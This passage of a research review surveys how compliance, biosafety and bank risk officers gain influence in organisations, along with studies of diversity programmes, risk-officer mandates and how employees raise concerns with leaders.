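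Workable rules were not always lenient. The sticker was stricter than the law required in buildings with working tanks, because the coordinators wanted a standard that scientists would follow reliably everywhere. The specialists objected that it would create more waste for collection. But for the laboratory doors, the coordinators recommended abolishing a precaution that experts had thought sensible, because no law required it. Scientists' convenience strongly influenced that decision, and neither study reports whether the decision made anyone less safe.

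The EPA returned in the seventh year, accepted that scientists did not follow every rule all the time, and released the university from its legal agreement. An outside inspector's verdict is better evidence than a low number of complaints, but this one mainly showed that Eastern could now detect breaches and respond to them.

Huising and Silbey consider this kind of work possible only when outside inspectors pose a credible threat, staff have unscheduled time, and managers leave them room to act. All three conditions were present at Eastern throughout, so the study cannot show what happens when one is missing. The unscheduled time seems most at risk, because senior administrators praised the best coordinators as talented individuals and did not notice the group effort behind their answers. A manager looking for savings could easily have cut the hours that made that effort possible.

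Scientists also kept much of the control. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, count academic laboratories among the hardest places to govern, because professors have high status and outsiders struggle to follow their work. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months inside one bioscience laboratory, describes scientists using their own judgement to combine safety rules with their expert practices. Safety officers who persuade scientists work within limits that the scientists set.

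### Go-betweens

Some policies require two professions to work together when neither wants the extra tasks. Kellogg (2014), in *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts*, compared how two community health centres carried out a reform related to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Professionals may leave new tasks undone if the tasks need knowledge outside their expertise, conflict with their idea of their job or seem beneath them. Lower-status workers can then make the reform happen by acting as brokers, or go-betweens.

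Kellogg found that when a problem is poorly defined, brokers can do better by keeping professions apart than by connecting them, as brokers usually try to do. Suppose a reform asks doctors and housing lawyers to help patients whose damp flats make them ill. A connecting broker would teach the doctor some housing law and bring the two together to agree on a common approach. A buffering broker would ask the patient about the flat, get a short letter about asthma from the doctor, and pass the lawyer only the information needed for the case. Each professional keeps doing familiar work, and the patient still gets help.

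Over time, such workers can make working between two professions an occupation of its own. But buffering leaves the doctors' and lawyers' habits mostly unchanged, so the new practice depends on the go-between and will probably stop if the organisation cuts her post.

### Medical assistants and their doctors

Managers can also reach professionals through the people who work for them. Kellogg (2018), in *Subordinate Activation Tactics*, observed the primary care departments of two American hospitals, which she calls River and Harbor, for 27 months. The hospitals belonged to the same parent organisation, and each received a $750,000 grant to introduce the same nine practices, including screening for depression and ordering overdue cancer tests before a patient left the building. Most of the doctors saw merit in the reforms but disliked standard procedures and additional routine work, and doctors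 faced no consequences for ignoring the new practices.

The managers, who were doctors themselves, first tried to win over their colleagues directly. They asked care teams to design the new procedures and brought supporters from every occupation together in separate meetings. These meetings resembled the relational spaces at Advent, but the supporters came from different care teams and had to return to colleagues who had not been won over. In this phase, an average of 6 per cent of doctors at each hospital used the new practices.

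River's managers then turned to the medical assistants, who weighed patients, took their blood pressure and kept the clinic running on time. The assistants earned about $18 an hour and had no formal authority over doctors, but each worked closely with three or four doctors who relied on her. Managers let the assistants meet on their own before staff meetings and, at their request, stopped moving them between teams to cover absences. Use of the new practices rose to 30 per cent. Only the five most skilled of the 15 assistants could overcome their doctors' resistance.

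The managers responded by giving every assistant what Kellogg calls positional tools, which make use of the assistant's place in the doctor's working day. One was a purple form with a box to tick when a patient was due for a cancer test. Another was a script in which assistants said that a doctor's cooperation would be "very helpful for me" instead of citing the policy. Assistants also tried a practice with one doctor and then told the others about it. One doctor gave in when she heard that a well-known sceptic had already done so. In the last phase, River's average reached 65 per cent.

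Harbor's managers kept trying to engage the doctors directly, and use there fell to 1 per cent. They began to count "huddles", short meetings in which doctor and assistant were supposed to review the day's patients before the clinic opened. The managers never defined a huddle strictly, so assistants counted any conversation about a patient. The tracking sheets recorded many huddles, but Kellogg did not see them happening regularly. Harbor's attempt to fix decoupling through measurement had created a new case of it.

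Neither hospital's computers could track the new practices, so these percentages rest on what doctors and assistants said in meetings and interviews. Some doctors at River may have overstated their use of the practices, but the gap between the hospitals is too large for that to explain it. The comparison is also fairer because the hospitals' different tactics came from their directors' past careers more than from any difference between the two groups of doctors. River's operations director had worked in community health, where assistants played a larger part, and Harbor's medical director had seen an earlier programme succeed by involving doctors.

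Interns at Advent had drawn confidence from the written rule, but River's assistants did better when they did not invoke it. The doctors resented instructions from managers but were used to doing small favours for an assistant they depended on. But under this approach doctors could decline any individual test, and only 25 per cent adopted the practice of getting patients to name someone to make medical decisions for them. Much of the extra work also fell to the lowest-paid people in the clinic.

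### New staff and a new boss

The officers and assistants described so far had to persuade existing staff, but an organisation can also change practice by hiring new people. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country before and after it decided to keep a policy only on paper. He found that the backgrounds and beliefs of the agency's powerful members influenced whether a gap between policy and practice opened, how it developed and whether it could last. Newly hired professionals came to practise what had been a ritual for their predecessors. A policy adopted for show can therefore become real practice, since a specialist hired to impress an inspector may recruit others who share her views.

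Replacement is slow, and it depends on newcomers gaining enough power to change the work before they adapt to it or leave. At Eastern, some newly hired coordinators never joined the group that made the system work, and some of these left within months. Tilcsik's agency may have been unusually open to this kind of change, because recruits hired after the end of communism probably differed more in outlook from their older colleagues than new staff in an ordinary company do. Senior managers who disagree with the newcomers can also hire different people.

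A leader with direct authority can put a policy into practice much faster. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an American urban elementary school that had long endorsed accountability in principle while leaving teachers to run their own classrooms. A new principal took the policy literally and began monitoring teachers closely. Their practice moved towards the policy, but they called the result "turmoil". They lost the routines they had relied on to know what to expect and to judge their own work, and many turned against her.

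One school cannot show how often this happens. A more patient principal, or one the teachers had chosen, might have met less resistance. But the case suggests that closing the gap between rule and practice is not always an improvement. Closing it suddenly at this school took away an arrangement that teachers relied on, which is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's argument. Command also requires someone with the right to watch the work and the willingness to keep watching, and most safety officers lack these.

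| Route | What it depends on | Where it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work (Huising) | Frequent access to the workplace | Assistants already do the menial jobs | Lower status, few records |
| Relational regulation (Huising and Silbey) | Outside inspection and free time | Managers fill the free time | Some precautions give way |
| Brokering (Kellogg) | Professionals willing to leave the tasks to others | The go-between's post disappears | Professionals' habits change little |
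| Enlisting subordinates (Kellogg) | Professionals who rely on their assistants | Assistants lack support or materials | More work for low-paid staff |
| Replacing personnel (Tilcsik) | Newcomers who gain power | Leaders hire people like themselves | Years of delay |
| Command (Hallett) | A boss who can watch the work | Staff unite against the boss | Conflict and lost routines |

### What officers trade for access

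Corporate ethics and compliance officers face much the same problem as the biosafety officers. Companies hire them partly to show regulators and the public that they take the law seriously, but the officers then have to convince their own colleagues that they are worth listening to. *Legitimating the Legitimate* (Treviño, den Nieuwenboer, Kreiner and Bishop, 2014) calls these efforts legitimacy work. Its evidence is what officers in American companies said in interviews, so it is a more reliable guide to how they tried to win acceptance than to whether their colleagues behaved differently afterwards.

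An officer who needs managers to accept her has a reason to soften the rule. A manager who expects her to say no can stop inviting her to meetings, and she then learns about decisions too late to influence them. If she approves a doubtful project to keep being invited, she keeps her access but gives up some of the influence it was meant to give her. An outsider who sees her good relations with the business can't tell whether people follow the rule or she has stopped insisting on it.

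The health physicists at Eastern avoided some of this, because they rarely adapted their rules. When they wanted goodwill, they offered floor space, cleaned up spills that researchers should have handled and, in one case, climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters. This work got them access and mostly kept the standard intact. By contrast, the coordinators gave up the closed doors, and River's managers let doctors refuse any particular test. An officer who can offer colleagues only her approval has nothing else to bargain with, so the division of work in an oversight function matters. A reviewer who also runs tests that engineers need, or finds faults that they would otherwise have to find themselves, can be useful to them and still refuse to sign.

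## Statistical studies of compliance and risk officers

Field studies show how an individual officer gets colleagues to listen, but not whether organisations that appoint such officers generally behave better than those that do not. Researchers try to answer that question with statistical studies that follow many organisations over years. The fullest evidence covers equal opportunity in American companies and risk-taking in American banks, two fields in which employers must file regular figures with the government.

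The main difficulty is selection, because firms choose whether to appoint an officer and the reasons for that choice may also affect the result. Suppose banks that appoint powerful risk officers lose less money in a crash than banks that do not. The officers may have restrained the traders, or the banks may have had cautious directors who hired the officers and would have lost less anyway. Selection can also make officers look less effective than they are, because a bank that is about to take bigger risks has good reason to hire someone to monitor those risks.

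### Offices as symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known reason for doubting that such appointments change much. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do about it. In a 1992 article, Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded. Their responses varied widely, according to a summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, and those that worked as displays of effort gained acceptance and spread. An equal opportunity office is one such display, because it signals to courts and employees that the employer is trying, whether or not it affects promotions. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, also argues that employers' ideas of compliance eventually shape how judges read the law.

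The people in these offices have divided loyalties. An affirmative action officer, whose job is to help bring more women and minority staff into the workforce, takes her salary from the employer whose conduct she has to check, a dilemma Edelman and three co-authors wrote about in 1991. The law is vague enough to allow a strict or a mild reading, and like any officer who needs managers to cooperate, she has a reason to choose the mild one.

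Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, note that employers cannot forbid employees to take a complaint to the authorities, but can encourage them to raise it inside the firm. The staff who handled such complaints tended to treat them as ordinary management problems, such as personality clashes, so a dispute could be settled without anyone asking whether the employer had broken the law.

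An office set up for show can outlast the pressure that produced it. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* traces employers' responses to antidiscrimination law from 1961 to 1996. By the time the Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s, the programmes that specialists had built in the 1970s had gained supporters inside the firms, and they survived as diversity management. Such programmes can last for decades without changing who becomes a manager.

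### Making someone responsible

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, tested whether diversity programmes changed who became a manager at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Medium-sized and large employers report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government each year, by broad type of job. The researchers matched these reports with interviews in which personnel managers said which of seven programmes their workplace had used, and when.

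Three of the programmes, which Kalev and colleagues call responsibility structures, gave someone responsibility for progress: a written affirmative action plan with annual goals, a committee drawn from different departments, and full-time diversity staff. Diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity records aimed to reduce managers' bias, while networking and mentoring programmes aimed to give women and minority staff better contacts.

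The researchers compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for trends that affected all workplaces and for changes in size, legal trouble and the local labour market. The table gives their estimates of the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash marks a change too small to tell apart from chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
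|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

The 19 per cent figure for committees and white women comes from a coefficient of 0.175 on a logarithmic scale. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.175 gives 1.19, which means 19 per cent higher odds. Odds are the share of managers inside a group divided by the share outside it. When the average workplace set up its committee, 23 per cent of its managers were white women, so the odds were 23 to 77, or 0.299. Multiplying by 1.19 gives 0.356, which corresponds to 26.2 per cent. A workplace with 100 managers would therefore have had about three more white women managers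 than without the committee. Allowing for statistical error, the figure lies between about two and four.

The gains for black managers look larger in the table than they were, because they start from very low numbers. The 27 per cent rise for black women took them only from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of managers.

Responsibility structures also seemed to make some other programmes work better. The estimated effect of training on white women's odds, for example, was about 14 per cent more favourable in workplaces that had also made someone responsible. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups, and federal compliance reviews by gains for white women and black men. Holding a government contract alone brought no such gains.

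Comparing a workplace with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a founder who always cared about equality, but not the effect of a change in attitude. For example, a new chief executive's concern for equality might lead to both a new committee and more promotions for women in the same year. To look for hidden causes, Kalev and colleagues added markers for the two and three years before each adoption, when a looming lawsuit might already have been influencing the firm. They also reran the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the programme at some point. The results held both times, but both checks could miss a change in attitude that coincided with the adoption.

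The contrast between programmes is more convincing than any single estimate, because a newly committed employer could just as well have chosen training, which brought no comparable gains. However, employers who wanted only a show of effort may have preferred training, which would make it look worse than it is. Better-designed research has since also suggested that training has limited effects. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a 2022 review that found small or no effects, and a large field experiment in which anti-bias training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination. The case for committees and officers still rests mainly on before-and-after comparisons.

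These results limit Edelman's argument without overturning it. An earlier study by her and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity by themselves, but they expanded recruitment programmes, which did. Kalev and colleagues controlled for such recruitment, so their figures for diversity staff show only what the staff added beyond it. Because the federal category of "management" includes every job above first-line supervisor, a firm could also improve its figures by appointing women to junior management without changing who held its executive posts. Full-time staff did no better overall than committees, which needed no new posts.

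### Risk officers in banks

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor who reviewed *Working Law*, thought that Edelman's conditions for symbolic compliance fitted financial regulation especially well. The rules are ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of success, and professionals stand between the law and the firm. She had noted earlier, in *Cosmetic Compliance* (2003), that the lawyers, consultants and personnel staff of the compliance profession stood to benefit when lawmakers responded to corporate scandals with internal codes and programmes. A bank's risk is also harder to measure than the number of managers it employs, because a bank can look safe for years while it builds up loans that will all fail together.

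Many banks responded to new rules around 2000 by appointing a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether that officer's standing made a difference. They studied 72 listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the banks' filings for 1994 to 2009 they built an index with six components. Four record whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two record whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience, and whether it meets more often than the average committee.

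Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7 per cent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk 5.4 per cent lower the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7 per cent. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2 per cent, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1 per cent.

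Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 11 per cent lower tail risk during the financial crisis. They appeared to hold fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for how steeply such holdings rose with a bank's size.

Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether cautious banks both avoid risk and build strong controls, or risky banks build strong controls because they need them. They used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to see which pattern was more common. Banks that did badly in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is a lasting trait, and comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting traits. To deal with attitudes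 that change, Ellul and Yerramilli used changes in the index at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, since a bank may copy its peers for reasons unrelated to its own appetite for risk. The results suggested that changing attitudes could not explain the whole link between strong controls and lower risk. But similar banks often answer to the same regulators, who may press them both to appoint stronger officers and to take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli concede that it is very difficult to separate the officer's effect from the bank's attitude.

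In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a group of borrowers repays its loans.

Part of their explanation is the officers' professional outlook. Risk officers had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for a given amount of risk. To someone with that training, a bank that is allowed to risk losing $100 million but risks only $60 million is wasting capacity. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that the officers cut the banks' safety margins because they thought these did nothing for shareholders. They saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the permitted limit.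 Earlier research had found that compliance specialists tend to exaggerate legal danger, which makes their jobs more important. Dobbin argued, in a talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), that risk officers instead advertised their ability to comply with the law and raise profits together.

The other part concerns everyone else in the bank. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the way people may feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. According to an account of the study from the University of Toronto, the new post signalled to other managers that someone else was taking care of risk, so they may have policed themselves less.

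Selection is a problem here too. A bank that plans to expand its derivatives business has reason to appoint a risk officer first, in which case the appointment would precede the expansion without causing it. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which points to this possibility.

### When the law forced banks to appoint them

Some banks made these appointments because the law required them to. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks above the same size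 threshold that already had one. Both groups faced the rest of the reform, so if the new committees and officers reduced risk, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to add them.

Their sample was 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, and their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell after the law passed, but no further at the 14 banks that had to add a committee than at the 38 that already had one. At the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, risk rose relative to the comparison group by an estimated 23 per cent of the typical bank's risk.

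The finding on officers is weak because 19 of the 23 banks above $50 billion already had one, so only four had to appoint one. Risk at those 19 had also risen more during the crisis and so had further to fall afterwards, which would make the other four look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

They also compared banks with assets just above and just below the $10 billion limit, reasoning that these banks were much alike apart from the legal duty. Again, they found no effect of committees. Too few banks were near the $50 billion limit to repeat the comparison for officers.

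The later version in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, extended the data to 2018 and reached the same conclusion. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary written for Columbia Law School's blog, the researchers report 120 analyses using five measures of risk. The new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of the analyses, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant difference in 83 per cent. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, and the 120 analyses overlap heavily.

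The word "risk" appeared in the average bank's annual filings 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was unrelated to the new committees and officers, according to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the researchers works.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have appointed officers without giving them power, though they wonder how likely that is when supervisors watch banks so closely. Alternatively, closer monitoring may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, so average risk hardly changed.

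The legal mandate reduces the selection problem but does not remove it. A bank of that size without a chief risk officer in 2010 was unusual, and what happened there may not apply to banks that want one. The timing is also unclear, since regulators did not propose the rule on officers until 2011 and it took effect only in 2015. Most importantly, the law could require banks to create the post but largely let them decide the officer's rank, pay and influence. The study therefore tests whether having the post matters, and provides little evidence on Ellul and Yerramilli's claim that having a strong officer matters.

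### Rank, pay, reporting line and outlook

| Study | Banks and years | What varies | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72, 1995–2010 | Standing of the officer and board committee | Share price falls on the worst days | Lower risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157, 1995–2010 | Appointment of an officer | Use of new derivatives | Higher use |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94, 2005–2015 | Appointment forced by law | Day-to-day share price movements | No clear effect |

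The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. A bank can hold many derivatives and still have small losses on bad days if it uses some of them as insurance. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had, if anything, slightly lower tail risk. Pernell and colleagues studied newer and less tested products, so the comparison is not exact, but one bank could fit both findings.

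The studies also measured different things about the risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli used a broad definition that included chief credit officers with bank-wide duties, and by 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer. Differences in the index by then could come only from the officer's rank and pay and from the board's committee. Over the whole period, the officer was an executive in only 40 per cent of cases and among the five best-paid people in 21 per cent. A high-ranking officer could hold risk down even if appointing one without rank does nothing, or does harm because colleagues become less careful.

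Evidence on pay gives some support to this reading. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which found lower default rates where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. Both studies use pay as a sign of the risk officer's importance. Ellul and Yerramilli leave her shares and options out of their pay measure, so their index does not show whether she gained personally when the bank took more risk. A well-paid officer whose bonus rises with trading profits may have less reason to object to risky trades than a poorly paid one.

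There is less evidence on reporting lines. Ellul and Yerramilli describe their index as a measure of independence, but none of its six components records whom the officer reports to or who can dismiss her. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference. The Dodd-Frank rules required officers to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Risk still did not fall, but this is weak evidence because there were only four new officers.

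Professional outlook alone cannot explain all the results. If risk officers wanted to push banks towards their limits, giving them higher rank should have made banks riskier, but Ellul and Yerramilli found the opposite. Officers' outlooks may differ from bank to bank, but none of these measures of rank, pay or appointment shows what an officer believes. Moral licensing fits the combined results better. Creating the post would make everyone else less careful, and only an officer with enough standing would make up for it. This explanation is a guess, because no one has tested the two effects together.

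Diversity staff, unlike risk officers, do not seem to have made their colleagues careless. Kalev and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people who knew someone would review their decisions showed less bias in assigning jobs. A trader whose positions the risk officer examines every morning is in a similar situation, but one who knows only that the bank has such an officer may feel that risk is someone else's job. Eastern's health physicists also made more frequent checks than its biosafety officers. The bank studies record a risk officer's title and pay, but not how often she checks on traders.

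## Studies of how employees raise issues with their leaders

A risk officer who checks on traders every morning will sooner or later find something that only a more senior person can stop, as will a nurse or a press operator. Management researchers use two concepts to study how employees raise such problems. Issue selling is employees' efforts to get senior managers to notice a concern and act on it. Employee voice is speaking up at work about problems or improvements.

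### Competing for attention

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea of issue selling in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). Top managers cannot attend to everything, so what they treat as important depends partly on who brings it to them and how. Middle managers are well placed to raise problems because they see daily operations and can reach executives. But they have reason to hold back, because a manager who pushes an issue that executives dismiss loses some of the credibility she will need for the next one.

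A manager who decides to raise an issue has to choose how to present it, for example as a threat, an opportunity, or part of a goal the executives already have. She can raise it alone and keep the credit and control, or bring in allies, who add weight but may want something different. She also chooses between channels such as a formal meeting, which puts the issue on the record, and a private talk, which lets an executive change his mind without losing face.

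The 1993 article was theoretical, whereas *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) drew on 82 accounts of issue selling from managers at a nonprofit hospital. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the 42 managers described successes and failures on matters such as patient safety, budgets and outdated practices. They talked about presenting issues as business plans, tying them to other goals, involving peers and superiors, preparing thoroughly and judging when to persist. These moves depended on knowing who would object, which arguments and meetings the hospital considered proper, and what its leaders were trying to achieve. A newly hired professional may lack this knowledge even if her case is good.

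The managers all worked at one hospital and gave their accounts from memory. A manager who remembers persuading executives may credit her own timing when they had already decided in her favour. The study therefore shows what experienced managers believe works, but not whether it does.

Earlier, in *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what they consider when deciding whether to raise an issue. The managers most often mentioned top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Fear of negative consequences discouraged them from doing so.

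Much of this work treats a pitch as a single event, but reformers usually have to try more than once. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows a group at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years trying to bring environmental concerns into the design of new processes. The group's tactics changed markedly as it gathered assets and learned from earlier attempts. Eastern's health physicists had similarly built up goodwill through years of favours.

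### Whether to speak

Employees deciding whether to speak up usually consider whether it is safe and whether it will help, and doubt about either can keep them quiet. An operator who is sure that her manager won't punish her may still say nothing if he ignored her last three warnings. In a survey reported in Harvard Business Review in 2010, a quarter of respondents had kept routine problems or ideas to themselves because they thought raising them would be a waste of time, and about 20 per cent had held back small everyday suggestions out of fear, according to notes on the article on the blog Some Selected Stories (*Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*). Managers who only promise not to punish anyone don't address the larger group's reason for staying quiet.

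In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they saw their general manager as open, meaning that the manager listened to ideas and acted on them. Psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not lead to personal harm, largely explained this link.

Leadership had a small effect on how much employees spoke up. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a detailed summary of the study, reports that leadership explained an extra 6 per cent of the variation among the crew. Among the shift managers, whom the researchers followed for ten months, it explained 2 per cent after they accounted for how much each person had spoken up before. Detert and Burris suggest that openness may matter more in other jobs, because restaurant workers who dislike their boss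 can easily find similar work nearby, whereas specialists whose skills suit only a few employers have more to lose.

The crew answered questions about both their managers and themselves, so contented employees might have answered favourably about both. The ten-month study reduces this problem, which makes its smaller estimate more trustworthy.

People do not always weigh the risks afresh. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found in interviews at a large corporation that staff held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, because of beliefs they took for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the article, lists the five beliefs that the researchers went on to measure:

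- The boss identifies with the present way of working, so criticising it means criticising him.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped to explain silence even after accounting for other known causes. They are a particular problem for safety concerns, because an early warning rarely comes with solid data and the person best able to act on it may be the boss's boss. A new manager who welcomes criticism may also hear none for a while, because his staff formed these beliefs under other managers.

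Speaking up and staying silent are also only weakly related. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the correlation between them is −0.15. Squaring this shows that differences in how much people speak up account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in how much they withhold. An engineer can make suggestions at every meeting and never mention the test result that worries her. A company that counts suggestions as evidence of a healthy culture can therefore miss the concerns that employees withhold.

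Lainidi and colleagues combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people. Burnout had a correlation of 0.43 with staying silent and −0.28 with speaking up. These correlations don't establish which came first. Staying silent may be exhausting, or exhausted people may have no energy left to argue. Either would be a problem for an oversight function, because officers whom colleagues have worn down may be the least likely to object.

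### What happens to people who challenge

Employees have some reason to fear speaking up. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic* page on upward communication summarises the paper's three studies. In 281 restaurants, managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as poorer performers and gave higher ratings to those who supported it. Burris then asked 45 business students and working professionals to play the manager and read an employee's comments. They saw challengers as less loyal and more threatening, and were less inclined to adopt their ideas. Challengers also received lower ratings and less support in 51 teams of undergraduates running an imaginary bookshop chain.

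Much other research seems to contradict this. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of 163 articles on what follows when employees speak up, found that managers mostly rate those employees as better performers. The results may differ partly because Burris compared challengers with supporters, whereas many other studies compare people who speak up more with people who speak up less. A manager could easily prefer a critic to someone who stays silent, and prefer a loyal defender to both.

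Researchers distinguish between promotive voice (suggesting improvements) and prohibitive voice (warning about harm). Nieberle and Fladerer report that managers are more likely to endorse suggestions than warnings. Employees who give warnings also tend to feel more anxious and drained, and to speak up less afterwards. This is a serious problem for safety staff, whose job is largely to give warnings.

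According to the review, managers feel more threatened when an employee raises a matter in public or skips a level of the hierarchy. They are more receptive to concerns phrased as questions and to important ideas that are easy to carry out. A colleague's public support can raise an employee's standing and make her idea seem better. If a manager rejects the idea but explains why considerately, the employee is more likely to try again. Even when a manager agrees, telling the employee to fix the problem herself may leave her overworked and sorry that she spoke.

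The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study in which employees close to their managers did not warn them more often than other employees did, and their warnings were no better received. The researchers had expected the opposite. An employee may not want to spoil a friendship, and a manager may not expect criticism from a friend.

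Detert, Burris and colleagues argue in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013) that whether speaking up helps a unit depends on the listener's power and position. Complaints shared only among colleagues may leave the problem unsolved. Talking to peers can still prepare people to speak to someone with power, as it did at Advent, but it cannot replace that conversation.

This research has a gap concerning internal enforcers. Nieberle and Fladerer define voice as discretionary, or not required, and exclude team voice, so their review does not cover joint letters by staff. *A Review Of Employee Voice Literature* (2026) covers seven influential frameworks, all developed between 1970 and 2011, and looks for gaps opened by digital communication and hybrid work. Much of the evidence does not cover a compliance officer who must report a breach and does so in a chat channel that 40 people can read.

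### Money or morals

Employees who care about a social issue often present it to management as good business. In slides for Ethical Systems (2016), the management researcher David Mayer cites earlier studies in which managers and employees tended to avoid moral language when trying to influence others at work. In *The money or the morals*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) used three field surveys and an experiment with a written scenario to test whether avoiding moral language is wise.

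Moral language was more influential than economic language, especially when the speaker tied it to the organisation's values or mission. The slides, which present an earlier version of the work, report no effect for the business case. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer taught, the issues included protecting the environment, expanding health care and reducing poverty. The researchers also tested why the moral appeal worked. Managers seemed to act because they expected to feel guilty if they refused. A wish to do good did not explain the result.

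The advantage was modest. The slides plot effectiveness on an axis running only from 5 to 6, so the groups differed by less than one point. In the surveys, employees chose their own arguments. An employee who knows that her manager cares about the environment will talk to him about duty, while one with a hard-nosed manager will talk about savings. The moral argument then looks stronger partly because it went to more receptive managers. The vignette avoids this bias because the researchers decided which argument each participant read.

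Guilt may also work badly over time, because a manager can respond by avoiding the employee who made him feel guilty instead of fixing the problem. None of these studies followed managers and employees long enough to find out whether this happens.

### Tempered radicals

Some employees spend years trying to change an organisation while building a career in it. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called them tempered radicals in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). Tempered radicals, such as feminists in a male-dominated firm, are committed both to their employer and to a cause or community that conflicts with the employer's dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully drew partly on their own experience as feminists in business schools.

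Tempered radicals pursue small wins, such as changing how one team recruits, which look too minor to provoke a fight but can show that a change is workable. They learn to speak the language of the organisation without giving up the language of their cause, and they keep friendships outside that remind them what they wanted. The position is lonely because colleagues may think them too extreme while fellow activists think they have sold out. Even sensible compromises can add up until little of the original aim is left. Calhoun's male reformers faced a more severe form of this strain, and most gave way within a year.

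The article offers a theory with illustrations, so it can't be used to estimate how many such people succeed. Those who leave or quietly stop trying are also harder to find than those who stay.

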